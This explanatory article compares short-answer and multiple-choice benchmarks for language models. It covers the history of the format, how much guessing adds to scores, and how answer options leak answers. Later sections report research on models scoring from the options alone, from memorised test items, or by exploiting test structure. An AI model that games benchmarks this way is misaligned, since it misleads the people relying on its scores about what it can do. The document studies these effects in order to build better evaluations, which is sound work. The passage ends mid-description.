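# Short-answer versus multiple-choice benchmarks: resistance to guessing and the costs of open answers

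## What are the two kinds of test, and why did multiple choice become the default?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) consist of questions with known answers, in two main formats. A multiple-choice question lists a handful of possible answers, and the model picks one. A short-answer question lists none, and the model replies with a few words, a number or an expression. Both formats are usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The format affects the score and how much work it takes to mark the responses.

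### One question in two forms

Suppose someone writing a benchmark wants to know whether a model has learned what the air on Mars consists of. In multiple-choice form the question might read:

> Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars?
> (A) nitrogen
> (B) carbon dioxide
> (C) argon
> (D) methane

The four printed answers are the options. The three wrong ones are called distractors, and a good distractor looks plausible to someone who does not know the answer. The question writer also records the reference answer, the one counted as correct, which here is B. To run the test, a short program builds a prompt (the text the model receives) from the question, the options and an instruction to finish with a single letter. The program then finds the letter in the model's response and compares it with B. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a model with 640 matches on a thousand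 questions has an accuracy of 64 percent. Nobody has to exercise any judgement once the question is written, but a model that knows nothing about Mars still has a one in four chance of choosing B.

In the short-answer form the prompt ends at the question mark, and the reference answer is the phrase "carbon dioxide". Here are five responses that a model might give:

- Carbon dioxide
- CO2
- Roughly 95 percent carbon dioxide, with some nitrogen and argon
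- Mostly nitrogen, with traces of carbon dioxide
- Carbon monoxide

A person who knows the answer can see that the top three are right and the other two wrong. A program that requires the exact wording of the reference answer accepts only "Carbon dioxide". If it instead accepts any response containing the words "carbon dioxide", it passes the response that mentions 95 percent, but it also passes "Mostly nitrogen, with traces of carbon dioxide" and still rejects "CO2". So a grader with some grasp of the language has to read each response. The grader is now usually a second language model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the response and returns a verdict. The verdicts are then scored as before, by averaging ones and zeros.

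### Producing an answer and recognising one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading in terms of sets. Each question $Q$ has a set $A_Q$ of all correct responses, and grading a model's response $R$ means deciding whether $R$ belongs to $A_Q$. If the set has only one member, comparing two strings is enough. In mathematics the set can be infinite, since one half is also 0.5 and 2/4, but a program that applies the rules of algebra can often show that two expressions are equal. Ordinary language has no comparable rules, and a correct sentence has too many paraphrases to list in advance.

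Multiple choice removes the need for the list. The model receives $Q$ with one member of $A_Q$, call it $a$, and some distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from outside the set, and it earns the point only by returning $a$. Grading becomes trivial because only one option is correct. But the model's task also changes, from producing a member of $A_Q$, which Chandak and colleagues call a generative task, to separating $a$ from $n$ particular wrong answers, which they call a discriminative one.

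How hard it is to pick out the right option depends on the distractors. If the distractors in the question about Mars were granite, olive oil and steel, anyone who knows what a gas is could pick carbon dioxide, and the question would no longer test astronomy. Even with plausible distractors, a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer unaided. Chandak and colleagues show a question that the model DeepSeek v3 answered correctly from a list of options but got wrong when given the question alone. This one example doesn't measure how often that happens.

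In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) dispute the argument that a model that reliably recognises good answers will also tend to give them. They cite research in which models were inconsistent between the answers they gave and the answers they endorsed. They grant that recognising a right answer is a useful skill in itself, for instance when a model ranks search results or judges another model's work, but argue that testing relies on it far too heavily. By their count, multiple-choice tasks made up 32 percent of HELM, a suite of evaluations from Stanford, 71 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79 percent of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, they estimate that only 7.2 percent of requests called for evaluating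 or comparing answers.

That mismatch does not settle whether multiple choice is a fair test of models. A written test of traffic rules looks nothing like driving, but it is still worth setting if the people who fail it drive worse. Similarly, the fairness of multiple choice depends on how well picking an answer predicts producing one, which researchers can measure by giving the same model the same questions with and without the options.

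### How schools came to multiple choice

Multiple choice is older than the computer and was designed to make marking quick and uniform. Most histories credit it to Frederick J. Kelly, an American educator who finished a doctoral thesis on teachers' marks in 1914. According to *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, by the humanities scholar Cathy Davidson, Kelly was bothered by how much marking depended on the individual teacher's judgement and how much of the teacher's time it took. His remedy was a question that left no room for interpretation. One item on his reading test listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and told children to draw a line around each animal useful on the farm. A child who underlined the cow instead of circling it got no marks.

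Accounts differ on when the format was invented and who deserves the credit. The state printing plant in Topeka issued Kelly's *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915) the year after the thesis, and his journal article on it followed in February 1916. NEA Today (2020), the magazine of an American teachers' union, notes that Arthur Otis, a psychologist, was eventually credited with the format. Otis did help to spread it. When the United States entered the First World War, its army needed to sort recruits quickly and turned to a group intelligence test that Otis had developed. Clarke, Madaus and colleagues (2000), in *Retrospective on educational testing and assessment in the 20th century*, report that by 1918 the army was giving the resulting tests to two million recruits. Multiple choice made that feasible because many questions fitted into a short sitting and unskilled clerks could score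 them.

Schools and colleges followed. The College Board, which ran entrance exams for American colleges, had set essays since 1901. In June 1926 it gave 8,000 candidates a new, mostly multiple-choice test, the Scholastic Aptitude Test, and by the late 1940s it had dropped the essays. Clarke and colleagues write that it did so partly because studies found that the new test predicted college performance as well as the essays did. These studies supported the proxy argument for students.

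Machines then made the format cheaper still. According to Hack Education's *multiple choice testing machines* (2015), a high school physics teacher named Reynold Johnson built a device that detected pencil marks and checked them against a key, and his work led to the IBM scoring machine of 1937. With the high-speed scanner that followed in 1955, a state could test every student for two or three dollars each and have the results in two to four weeks, according to Clarke and colleagues. The machines also helped to set the number of options. The patents seem to assume five, though Audrey Watters, who writes Hack Education, could find no firm explanation for that number. Four or five options became the custom, and on a test with four, a blind guesser can expect a score of 25 percent.

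Teachers objected from the beginning. They argued that essays show whether a student can connect and organise ideas, while multiple choice rewards memory for isolated facts. According to Veritas Journal, which cites no source, Kelly himself came to regret the effects of standardised testing, tried to reverse them as president of the University of Idaho and lost his post for it. Other records fit this story poorly. The University of Idaho archives list him as president only from June 1928 to June 1930, and Time, announcing his successor, wrote that he had resigned after a quarrel with the State Board of Education about money. Kelly may well have had doubts about the tests, but the story of his dismissal seems to be a legend.

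### How AI testing followed

According to Balepur and colleagues, the first multiple-choice questions used to test language software came directly from exams written for people, and in 1988 solving them counted as part of a "grand challenge" for AI. Question sets written for this purpose, covering common sense and reading comprehension, appeared between 2011 and 2013. At first, researchers usually had the model score each option separately and took the one with the highest score. In 2023 Robinson and Wingate showed that the question could easily be put in the prompt with all its options, as on a school exam, and this soon became standard.

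MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, did the most to make multiple choice the default. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them from real examinations such as the American medical licensing exam, and developers regularly reported their scores on it when announcing models. As scores rose, researchers looked for harder questions but mostly kept the multiple-choice format. GPQA (2023) consists of graduate-level science questions written by specialists, with precautions against options that give the answer away. MMLU-Pro (2024) raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options.

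Short-answer benchmarks existed throughout this period, but mainly where the set of correct answers was small or easy to check. In SQuAD (2016), the answer is a phrase copied from a given passage, so a program can compare strings. The answers in TriviaQA (2017) are mostly names, and the dataset lists accepted variants. GSM8K (2021) contains school arithmetic problems whose answers are numbers. Computer code could also be checked automatically, because a program can run and test it. For other tasks, multiple choice had no cheap alternative. Human experts were too slow and expensive to read thousands of free answers for every new model, and software could not yet grade them reliably. Chandak and colleagues, who advocate grading by language model, write that the method would have looked much less convincing two years before their 2025 tests.

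As models became better graders, short-answer tests of general knowledge returned. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 brief factual questions, each written to have only one right answer. A ChatGPT model compares every response with the reference answer. Because TriviaQA had become too easy for leading models, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four sample responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-4o, then among the company's strongest models, answered 38.2 percent correctly. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by subject experts. Most require a short exact answer, but some are multiple choice.

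Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, appeared in the same period. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example from 2024, scored 42.7 percent on SimpleQA.

Supporters of this return to open answers claim that they resist guessing better than multiple choice does. For example, one SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model that doesn't know the answer, Michio Sugeno, is very unlikely to guess it, because it has no list of names to choose from. A second claim in the debate is that open answers are slower and more expensive to grade, and more prone to grading mistakes, because a person or a model must read each one. Chandak and colleagues dispute at least part of this. In their tests, running a benchmark with a model as grader cost no more than running it as multiple choice.

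## How much of a score can blind guessing supply?

A model that guesses blindly on every question of a four-option test scores 25 percent on average. Most models can answer some questions without guessing, and the more they can answer, the less of their score comes from guessing. A short formula from educational testing estimates how much does.

### The know-or-guess model

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $t$ of the questions and gets all of those right. On the remaining share, $1 - t$, it has no idea and picks one of the $k$ options at random, so it succeeds one time in $k$. Its expected accuracy $p$ is

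$$p = t + \frac{1 - t}{k}$$

The fraction on the right is the contribution of luck. If the model knows nothing, $t$ is zero and the accuracy is $1/k$, the chance level. As $t$ grows, fewer questions remain to guess at and luck contributes less:

| Share of questions known | Two options | Four options | Ten options | No guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 32.5% | 19% | 10% |
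| 20% | 60% | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 91% | 90% |

Guessing inflates low scores far more than high ones. With four options per question, it adds an average of 25 percentage points to the score of a model that can't answer any of the questions, but only 2.5 points if the model can already answer 90% of them.

To get from a score back to knowledge, subtract $1/k$ from both sides, which leaves $p - 1/k = t(1 - 1/k)$, and divide:

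$$t = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Chance-corrected accuracy is 0 for a score at chance level and 1 for a perfect score. A model that gets 640 of 1,000 four-option questions right has a corrected accuracy of (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75, or 52 percent. This matches a model that answers 520 questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 480, getting a quarter of them (120) right, for a total of 640.

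Examiners have long used the same correction in another form, giving one point for each right answer and taking off $1/(k-1)$ for each wrong one. Here that gives 640 minus a third of 360, which is again 520. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) collected 21 ways of scoring such questions and report that Holzinger first described this one in 1924. The deduction may change how people answer if examiners announce it beforehand, but it only rescales the score if they apply it afterwards.

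*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction for guessing to AI models' scores on 670 four-option problems in atmospheric science. The correction lowered the score of the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, from 57.0 to 42.7 percent, but that of the strongest, Gemini-3.1-Pro, only from 94.5 to 92.7 percent.

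The correction can't change the order of the models if every question has the same number of options, because it subtracts the same amount from every score and then multiplies by the same factor. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, confirmed this in simulated five-option exams. The same candidates passed whether a wrong answer lost them nothing, a quarter of a point or a whole point, as long as the pass mark was adjusted to the scoring rule. If passing requires knowing half the answers, for example, the pass mark without deductions should be 60 percent, because a candidate who knows half and guesses the rest can expect that score.

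In a test that mixes question types, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on questions where a guesser would also get 0.5, but it is above chance where a guesser would get 0.25 (*FactoryBench*, 2026). Some benchmark designers therefore correct for guessing question by question. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, puts the chance of a lucky guess at one half for a yes/no answer, $1/N$ for a choice from $N$ listed options and zero for a number or free text. A wrong answer then scores −1 on a yes/no question, −1/3 on a four-option question and 0 on a question that calls for a number.

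Among the 28 models Epstein tested, Llama 4 Maverick fell from 51.5 to 45.6 percent under this correction, while GPT-6 Astra Pro stayed at 92.7. Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 83.9 to 83.2 before the correction and trailed it by 81.9 to 82.1 after. Neither order is reliable, because with so few questions the uncertainty around each raw score spans about twelve points.

### When models don't guess blindly

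The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, and that a blind guess is equally likely to pick any option. Pink and colleagues state both assumptions and present their version as a simplified baseline. Kanzow and colleagues expect most exam candidates to have partial knowledge and to make informed guesses.

When the assumptions fail, the corrected score can be too high or too low. A model that can't name a single answer but can always rule out two of the four options scores 50 percent, and by the formula it knows a third of the answers. A model that has learned a common misconception scores below 25 percent on a test whose distractors were based on that misconception, so its corrected accuracy is negative.

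Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, give evidence that models do not guess evenly. They recorded how much probability 189 models assigned to each option on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. For example, on a question whose right answer was the Sun, models with partial knowledge favored Saturn among the wrong options. Using only the wrong answers, they ranked the models by ability in nearly the same order as with all the data (a rank correlation of 0.943, where 1 means the same order). That would be impossible if models without the answer picked at random, because their choice of wrong option would then carry no information. The analysis also accounts for models' preferences for particular positions in the list, regardless of the options' content. However, the models had to answer immediately, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length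 first.

Giving the same answer every time can beat random guessing if the answer key is uneven. A model that always answers A scores 25 percent when a quarter of the right answers are A, and more when A is overrepresented. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, found such an imbalance in Vietnam's school-leaving exams. One part of these exams groups four true/false statements into a question worth one point, and candidates earn 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 point for getting none, one, two, three or all four right. Flipping a coin for each statement earns 0.306 points on average, compared with 0.25 for guessing at a four-option question. The official keys contained the pattern true, true, false, false in 14.5 percent of questions, while an even key would have it in 6.25 percent. Entering this pattern every time earned between 11 and 24 percent of the marks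 on an exam, and it beat coin flipping on 18 of 20 exams. Nguyen and colleagues chose the pattern without looking at the exam on which they tried it, so they did not fit it to that exam's key.

The floor of a test is the score of the best strategy that ignores the questions, which can be higher than the $1/k$ expected from random guessing among $k$ options. The floor rises further if the wording of the options gives answers away, an effect separate from luck.

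Item response theory, the branch of statistics that many large examination programmes use, does not have to fix the floor at $1/k$. It estimates the properties of each question from the responses of many test-takers. In its three-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b$ shifts the curve along the ability scale, and the discrimination $a$ sets how steeply it rises. The guessing parameter $c$, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits to Birnbaum in 1968, is the probability of a right answer from someone of very low ability. Setting $c$ to $1/k$ and writing $t$ for the S-curve's value gives back the know-or-guess formula. *Quantifying construct validity in large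 language model evaluations* (2026) does fix $c$ in this way. Estimating it instead lets the floor rise for a question with a silly distractor and fall for one with a tempting distractor. The drawback is that the data usually pin $c$ down poorly, as Fei and colleagues note.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted such models to the responses of about a hundred language models. They used two benchmarks: MGSM, which has school mathematics problems without options, and a multilingual version of the four-option MMLU. They selected the more informative half of the questions twice, once with a guessing parameter and once without. The overlap between the two selections, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 for the mathematics problems and 0.59 for MMLU. Dhar and colleagues suggest that guessing is close to zero in the open mathematics problems,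 so allowing for it changes little, but that it matters in MMLU. This evidence is indirect, and the overlap for MMLU may also be lower because they split it into sets of about 66 questions, against 250 in mathematics, and selections from small sets are less stable.

### Guessing blurs comparisons

Even where the correction gets the average right, it can't remove the noise that luck adds. If two models know 10 and 20 percent of the answers, their expected scores on a four-option test are 32.5 and 40 percent, so guessing narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 7.5. Guessing also makes each score less predictable, because the score now depends partly on the luck of hundreds of guesses.

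A researcher who wants to know whether such a gap is real compares it with its standard error, the typical amount by which the measured gap would vary from one sample of questions to another. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors. If each model answers $n$ independent questions, the gap reaches this threshold when

$$n = 1.96^2 \times \frac{p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With the scores of 0.325 and 0.40, $n$ is about 314 questions per model. Without guessing, the scores are 0.10 and 0.20 and $n$ is about 96. So the same comparison takes more than three times as many questions when there are four options to guess from. Even with 314 questions, random variation would leave the measured gap short of the threshold about half the time. Clearing the threshold four times out of five takes about 640 questions with guessing and about 200 without.

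The chance correction doesn't help tell models apart, because it widens the gap back to 10 points but increases the standard error by the same factor. Guessing interferes less with comparisons between stronger models, since they have fewer questions to guess at. Separating models that know 80 and 90 percent of the answers takes about 134 four-option questions, compared with 96 without guessing.

Many benchmarks are too small to provide this much evidence. GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of the GPQA science questions, has 198 questions with four options each. If a model guessed every answer, its score would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 198}$, or about 3 points, so 95 percent of such scores would fall between roughly 19 and 31 percent. The 7.5-point gap between the two weak models above would be about 1.6 standard errors if each answered a different set of 198 questions.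 In practice models answer the same questions, which cancels some of the noise from uneven difficulty, but the noise from each model's own guesses remains.

The problem was most obvious with small models. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, observed that most of them scored around 25 percent on MMLU, which made them hard to compare. That was one of their reasons for moving to questions without options. Adding more options or pooling the options of several questions into one list also makes guessing less effective. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) shows that when five questions share their options, the chance of guessing any one answer falls from one in four to one in twenty.

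GPQA Diamond has enough questions that blind guessing is very unlikely to produce a good score. A score of 40 percent, for example, is almost five standard deviations above chance.

### The floor of a short-answer test

A model can still guess when the options are removed, but its chance of being right changes. The guessing floor for a question is the probability of the most likely answer, given only what the question reveals. With $k$ well-made options, the floor is $1/k$. Without options, it depends on how many answers are plausible and how evenly the probability is spread among them. A yes/no question has a floor of at least one half in either format.

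Consider an invented question: in what year did the town of Marrowby open its first public library? A model that has never come across Marrowby may still know that towns like it mostly opened libraries between 1880 and 1919. If those 40 years are equally likely, the best guess is right 2.5 percent of the time. Small changes to the question or the grading move this figure a long way:

- If the question asks for the exact day, there are about 14,600 possibilities and the floor is below 0.01 percent.
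- If the question asks for the decade, only four answers are plausible and the floor is 25 percent, as on a four-option test.
- If the grader accepts answers within two years of the right one, the floor is 12.5 percent.
- If the grader accepts answers within 1 percent of the right one, the guess "1900" passes for 38 of the 40 possible years, and the floor is 95 percent.

The last rule is lenient for years, since 1 percent of 1900 is 19 years. Relative tolerance suits measured quantities, which can range over many orders of magnitude, but it raises the score from blind guessing there too. Suppose a model knows only that a quantity lies between 10 and 100, and that it is as likely to be between 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40. Its best guess will be within 5 percent of the right value about 4 percent of the time, and within 20 percent about 18 percent of the time.

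In practice the effect can be much smaller. Ran and colleagues also had models compute answers without seeing options and graded the results at several tolerances. Widening the tolerance from 5 to 20 percent raised the six models' scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points. Some of that rise probably came from sound calculations with slightly different rounding or constants, so lucky hits can't have added much.

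Wei and colleagues classified 32.8 percent of the answers in OpenAI's SimpleQA as dates, 24.1 percent as people, 15.3 percent as numbers, 9.9 percent as places and 18.0 percent as something else. Dates and numbers are the easiest to guess. If every date were as easy to guess as the Marrowby year, and a guesser got one number in ten right, these two groups would add only about 2.4 percentage points to the score. The real figure for dates should be lower, because some questions ask for more than the year, such as the day, month and year an album was certified gold.

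The published results also give a rough upper limit on the score that blind guessing can supply. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted all but 0.9 percent of the questions and got 8.6 percent right, and it must have known some of those answers. Screening the questions against OpenAI's own models probably helped keep the score from guessing low, since it would tend to remove the most guessable questions.

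Treating the floor as exactly zero is thus a convenient approximation, which Epstein makes for every number in AusClinBench and Nguyen and colleagues make for the short answers in the Vietnamese exams. It is least safe where the answers are small whole numbers. AusClinBench includes questions on vaccination ages and the intervals between doses, and knowing how such schedules usually look leaves only a few plausible numbers to guess from.

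Designers of mathematics benchmarks have worked hardest to prevent guessing, because their questions often have a single number as the answer. FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that the institute Epoch AI introduced in late 2024, has what *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "guessproofness" constraints, meaning that its problems should have answers a model can't simply guess. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that FrontierMath accepts only answers that are numbers or mathematical objects a program can handle. They doubt that checking final answers is fully reliable even then, since it could favour systems that are good at guessing.

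Luong and colleagues followed a similar rule for IMO-AnswerBench, their set of 400 problems adapted from mathematical olympiads. They avoided yes/no questions and rewrote problems so that the answer would be hard to guess. One original problem asks which whole numbers have a certain property, and the answer is all odd numbers and all powers of 2. The new version asks how many such numbers there are from 2 to 2000, and the answer is 1009. Someone who spots only the odd numbers would answer 999 and be marked wrong.

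Other rewrites give less protection. The original version of one problem asks whether a whole number with a certain property exists, so a coin flip has an even chance of being right. The new version asks for the smallest such number, and the answer is 3, one of the first numbers anyone guessing would try.

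## What do the answer options give away besides a lucky guess?

A model that reads the answer options can do better than random guessing, even on a question it could not answer without them, because their wording and the relations between them often hint at which one is right.

### Ways to get from the options to the answer

Picking the odd one out takes the least knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives the example of a school question asking what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, without the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the right answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas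 stove, which is also right, the model chose the glass bottle.

Ruling out wrong options takes some knowledge of the subject, and each one a model rules out improves its odds of guessing correctly among the rest. On a ten-option question, ruling out six leaves a one-in-four chance.

Working backwards means testing each option against the question. It helps when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose a question asks for the integral of $\ln x$ and offers $1/x$, $x \ln x$, $x \ln x - x$ and $(\ln x)^2/2$. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only takes differentiation, which follows fixed rules. Differentiating each option shows that the third is correct, because its derivative is $\ln x$.

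A model can also calculate a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option. If it calculates 47.1 when the right answer is 48.6, it fails a short-answer question, but it gets the point if the options are 12.2, 27.0, 48.6 and 97.2. Question writers can make this harder by using the results of common mistakes as distractors, so a model making one of those mistakes finds its wrong answer among the options.

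Finally, a model that sees only the answer options can try to reconstruct the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives the example of the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Three of these do not degrade, so the question is probably about recycling, and the can is the likely answer.

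### Answering without seeing the question

Deleting the question is the simplest way to measure how much the options reveal. If the options held no clues, accuracy without the question (choices-only accuracy) would be at chance level. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four language models this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

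Chandak and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples that contained the options and the right choice but no question. Where a benchmark came with a separate training set, they used that. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column of the table corrects for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
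|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The answer options in MMLU, which has many questions from real examinations, give away the least. MMMU-Pro's questions are about pictures, and the model received neither the picture nor the question.

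Two of the benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. After Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out scored well on it, a second version came out with a single distractor per question. That leaves no odd one out, but the trained model still picked the right answer 83 percent of the time. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The cleaning lowered choices-only accuracy for models that had no special training, but the trained model scored higher on the cleaned version than on the original.

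Adding distractors written by a language model seems to have made the right answer easier to pick without the question. Choices-only accuracy rose from 39 percent on MMLU to 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, although MMLU-Pro's ten options should have made it much lower, and the figure corrected for chance nearly doubled. Chandak and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere. Their method reached 61 percent on a copy of MMLU for which a language model wrote both the questions and the options. The options in SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA that experts wrote with help from language models, also revealed a good deal about the answers, despite the precautions that GPQA's designers had taken.

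A likely reason is that the right answer and the added distractors have different authors. If the right answer comes from an exam and GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the wrong ones, any habit of GPT-4 Turbo's, such as a typical length or turn of phrase, marks an option as wrong. The *BenchMarker* audit, in which language models checked each question against a list of writing rules, also found that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right answer from 10 to 22 percent. For a question about the change in an element's atomic number, the recorded answer was "zero" and one of the new distractors was "does not change". Flaws like that lower the scores of models that know the answer, so a lower score on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily mean its questions are harder.

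The comparison between the two benchmarks is imperfect because MMLU-Pro also dropped questions that were easy for most models. The trained model's score also measures how well a program can learn to separate right from wrong options from labelled examples, a kind of training that ordinary test-takers don't get. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the options of MMLU-Pro, without training it, it scored 23 percent, still more than twice the chance level.

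### Memory, inference or surface clues

One possible explanation for choices-only accuracy is that the model has seen the test before. Benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may remember which of the four options was marked as right. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Question Really Matter?* that memorization is the main cause. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. Given only MMLU's options, the best model, Qwen2-72B, scored 48.8 percent, compared with about 83 percent when it could also read the questions. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so a preference for certain positions can't explain the score. When they kept the right answer and replaced the three distractors with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B fell to 35.3 percent.

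Cao and colleagues then created the effect on purpose by training a LLaMA-2 model on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8 to 63.1 percent on those subjects and from 27.7 to 36.5 percent on 15 others. On a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, a LLaMA-3 model's choices-only accuracy rose from 33.3 to 62.9 percent on the subjects it had trained on and from 32.0 to 34.4 percent on the others.

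These experiments show that memorising questions can produce high choices-only scores, but they are weaker evidence that memorisation explains the scores of models as released. Swapping the distractors also removes the clues from which a model could reconstruct the question, so reconstruction would explain the drop to 35.3 percent equally well. The nine-point rise on MMLU subjects outside the training data suggests that some clues carry over between subjects. In their earlier study, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found no evidence that memorisation alone was responsible.

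Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text, and had them either answer at once or write out their reasoning first. Every model beat chance when it saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning helped in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options, where longer reasoning added little.

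The researchers then read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some relied on surface clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, discarded false statements, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. These guesses matched the real question in meaning in 83 percent of the cases where the model chose the right option and 9 percent of those where it didn't. For MMLU the figures were 77 and 13 percent. Written explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its choice. The researchers ran three checks for this, such as whether the explanations mentioned hints planted in the options, and treat them as soft evidence.

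*BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone while guessing wrongly what the question was. On TruthfulQA, choices-only success was 83 percent, but only 6 percent of the questions had a shortcut by this definition. The rate was 12 percent for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so by this measure MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors did not make shortcuts more common.

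Some models may have recalled questions that the strict count treats as inferred, since the same audit found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's questions online. The strict count also treats a correct reconstruction as harmless. That is reasonable for finding badly written questions, since a model must know something about recycling to reconstruct a question about it. But it is too generous for a comparison with short-answer tests, because the model still saw the right answer.

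Filtering out questions that a model can answer from the options alone doesn't protect a benchmark for long. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports results on 400 legal questions that had already passed such a filter, with models shown only the answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 52.4 percent correctly. DeepSeek R1 stayed at chance with 23.1 percent, though it wrote more than 1,300 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question. Both are reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length can't account for the difference.

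### Do models use these clues when they can read the question?

A person who could pass a quiz by spotting the odd one out might still read the questions and answer them honestly, and the same may be true of models. Choices-only experiments can't show whether models do this, because they remove the question.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, designed a test that a model cannot do well on if it ignores the question. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a distractor for the other, and gave both questions only those two options. For example, the answer to one might be "the sun" and the answer to the other "the rain". A model that looked only at the options would choose the same one both times and get one of the two questions wrong, so it could not score above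 50 percent.

They found 820 such questions and ranked 12 models on both these and the original benchmarks. The two rankings were almost the same, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical order) of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt. No model dropped sharply, as it would have if its original rank had depended on clues in the options. In the *BenchMarker* audit, removing the questions with shortcuts also left the order of ten models unchanged.

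Both results concern rankings, though. If the options raised every model's score by ten points, the order would stay the same but every score would be too high. The 12 models date from 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models, which can try out each option at much greater length before answering.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at the size of the scores. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covers 25 models and later versions cover 27, all of them on 15 benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks were written as multiple choice, such as MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Others, such as GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, had free answers, and for most of these the distractors came from wrong answers that 60 open models had given. The researchers changed only the presentation of a question, never its content:

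| Setup | When the model sees the options | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Never | All |
| Standard multiple choice | Before it starts to reason | All |
| Multiple choice with "none" | Before it starts to reason; one option reads "No other option is correct" | All |
| Answer, then pick | After it has answered freely; it must then name a letter at once | Non-reasoning |
| Answer, then reason again | After it has answered freely; it may reason again before choosing | Reasoning |

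They also ran the last two setups with a "none" option, which makes seven in all.

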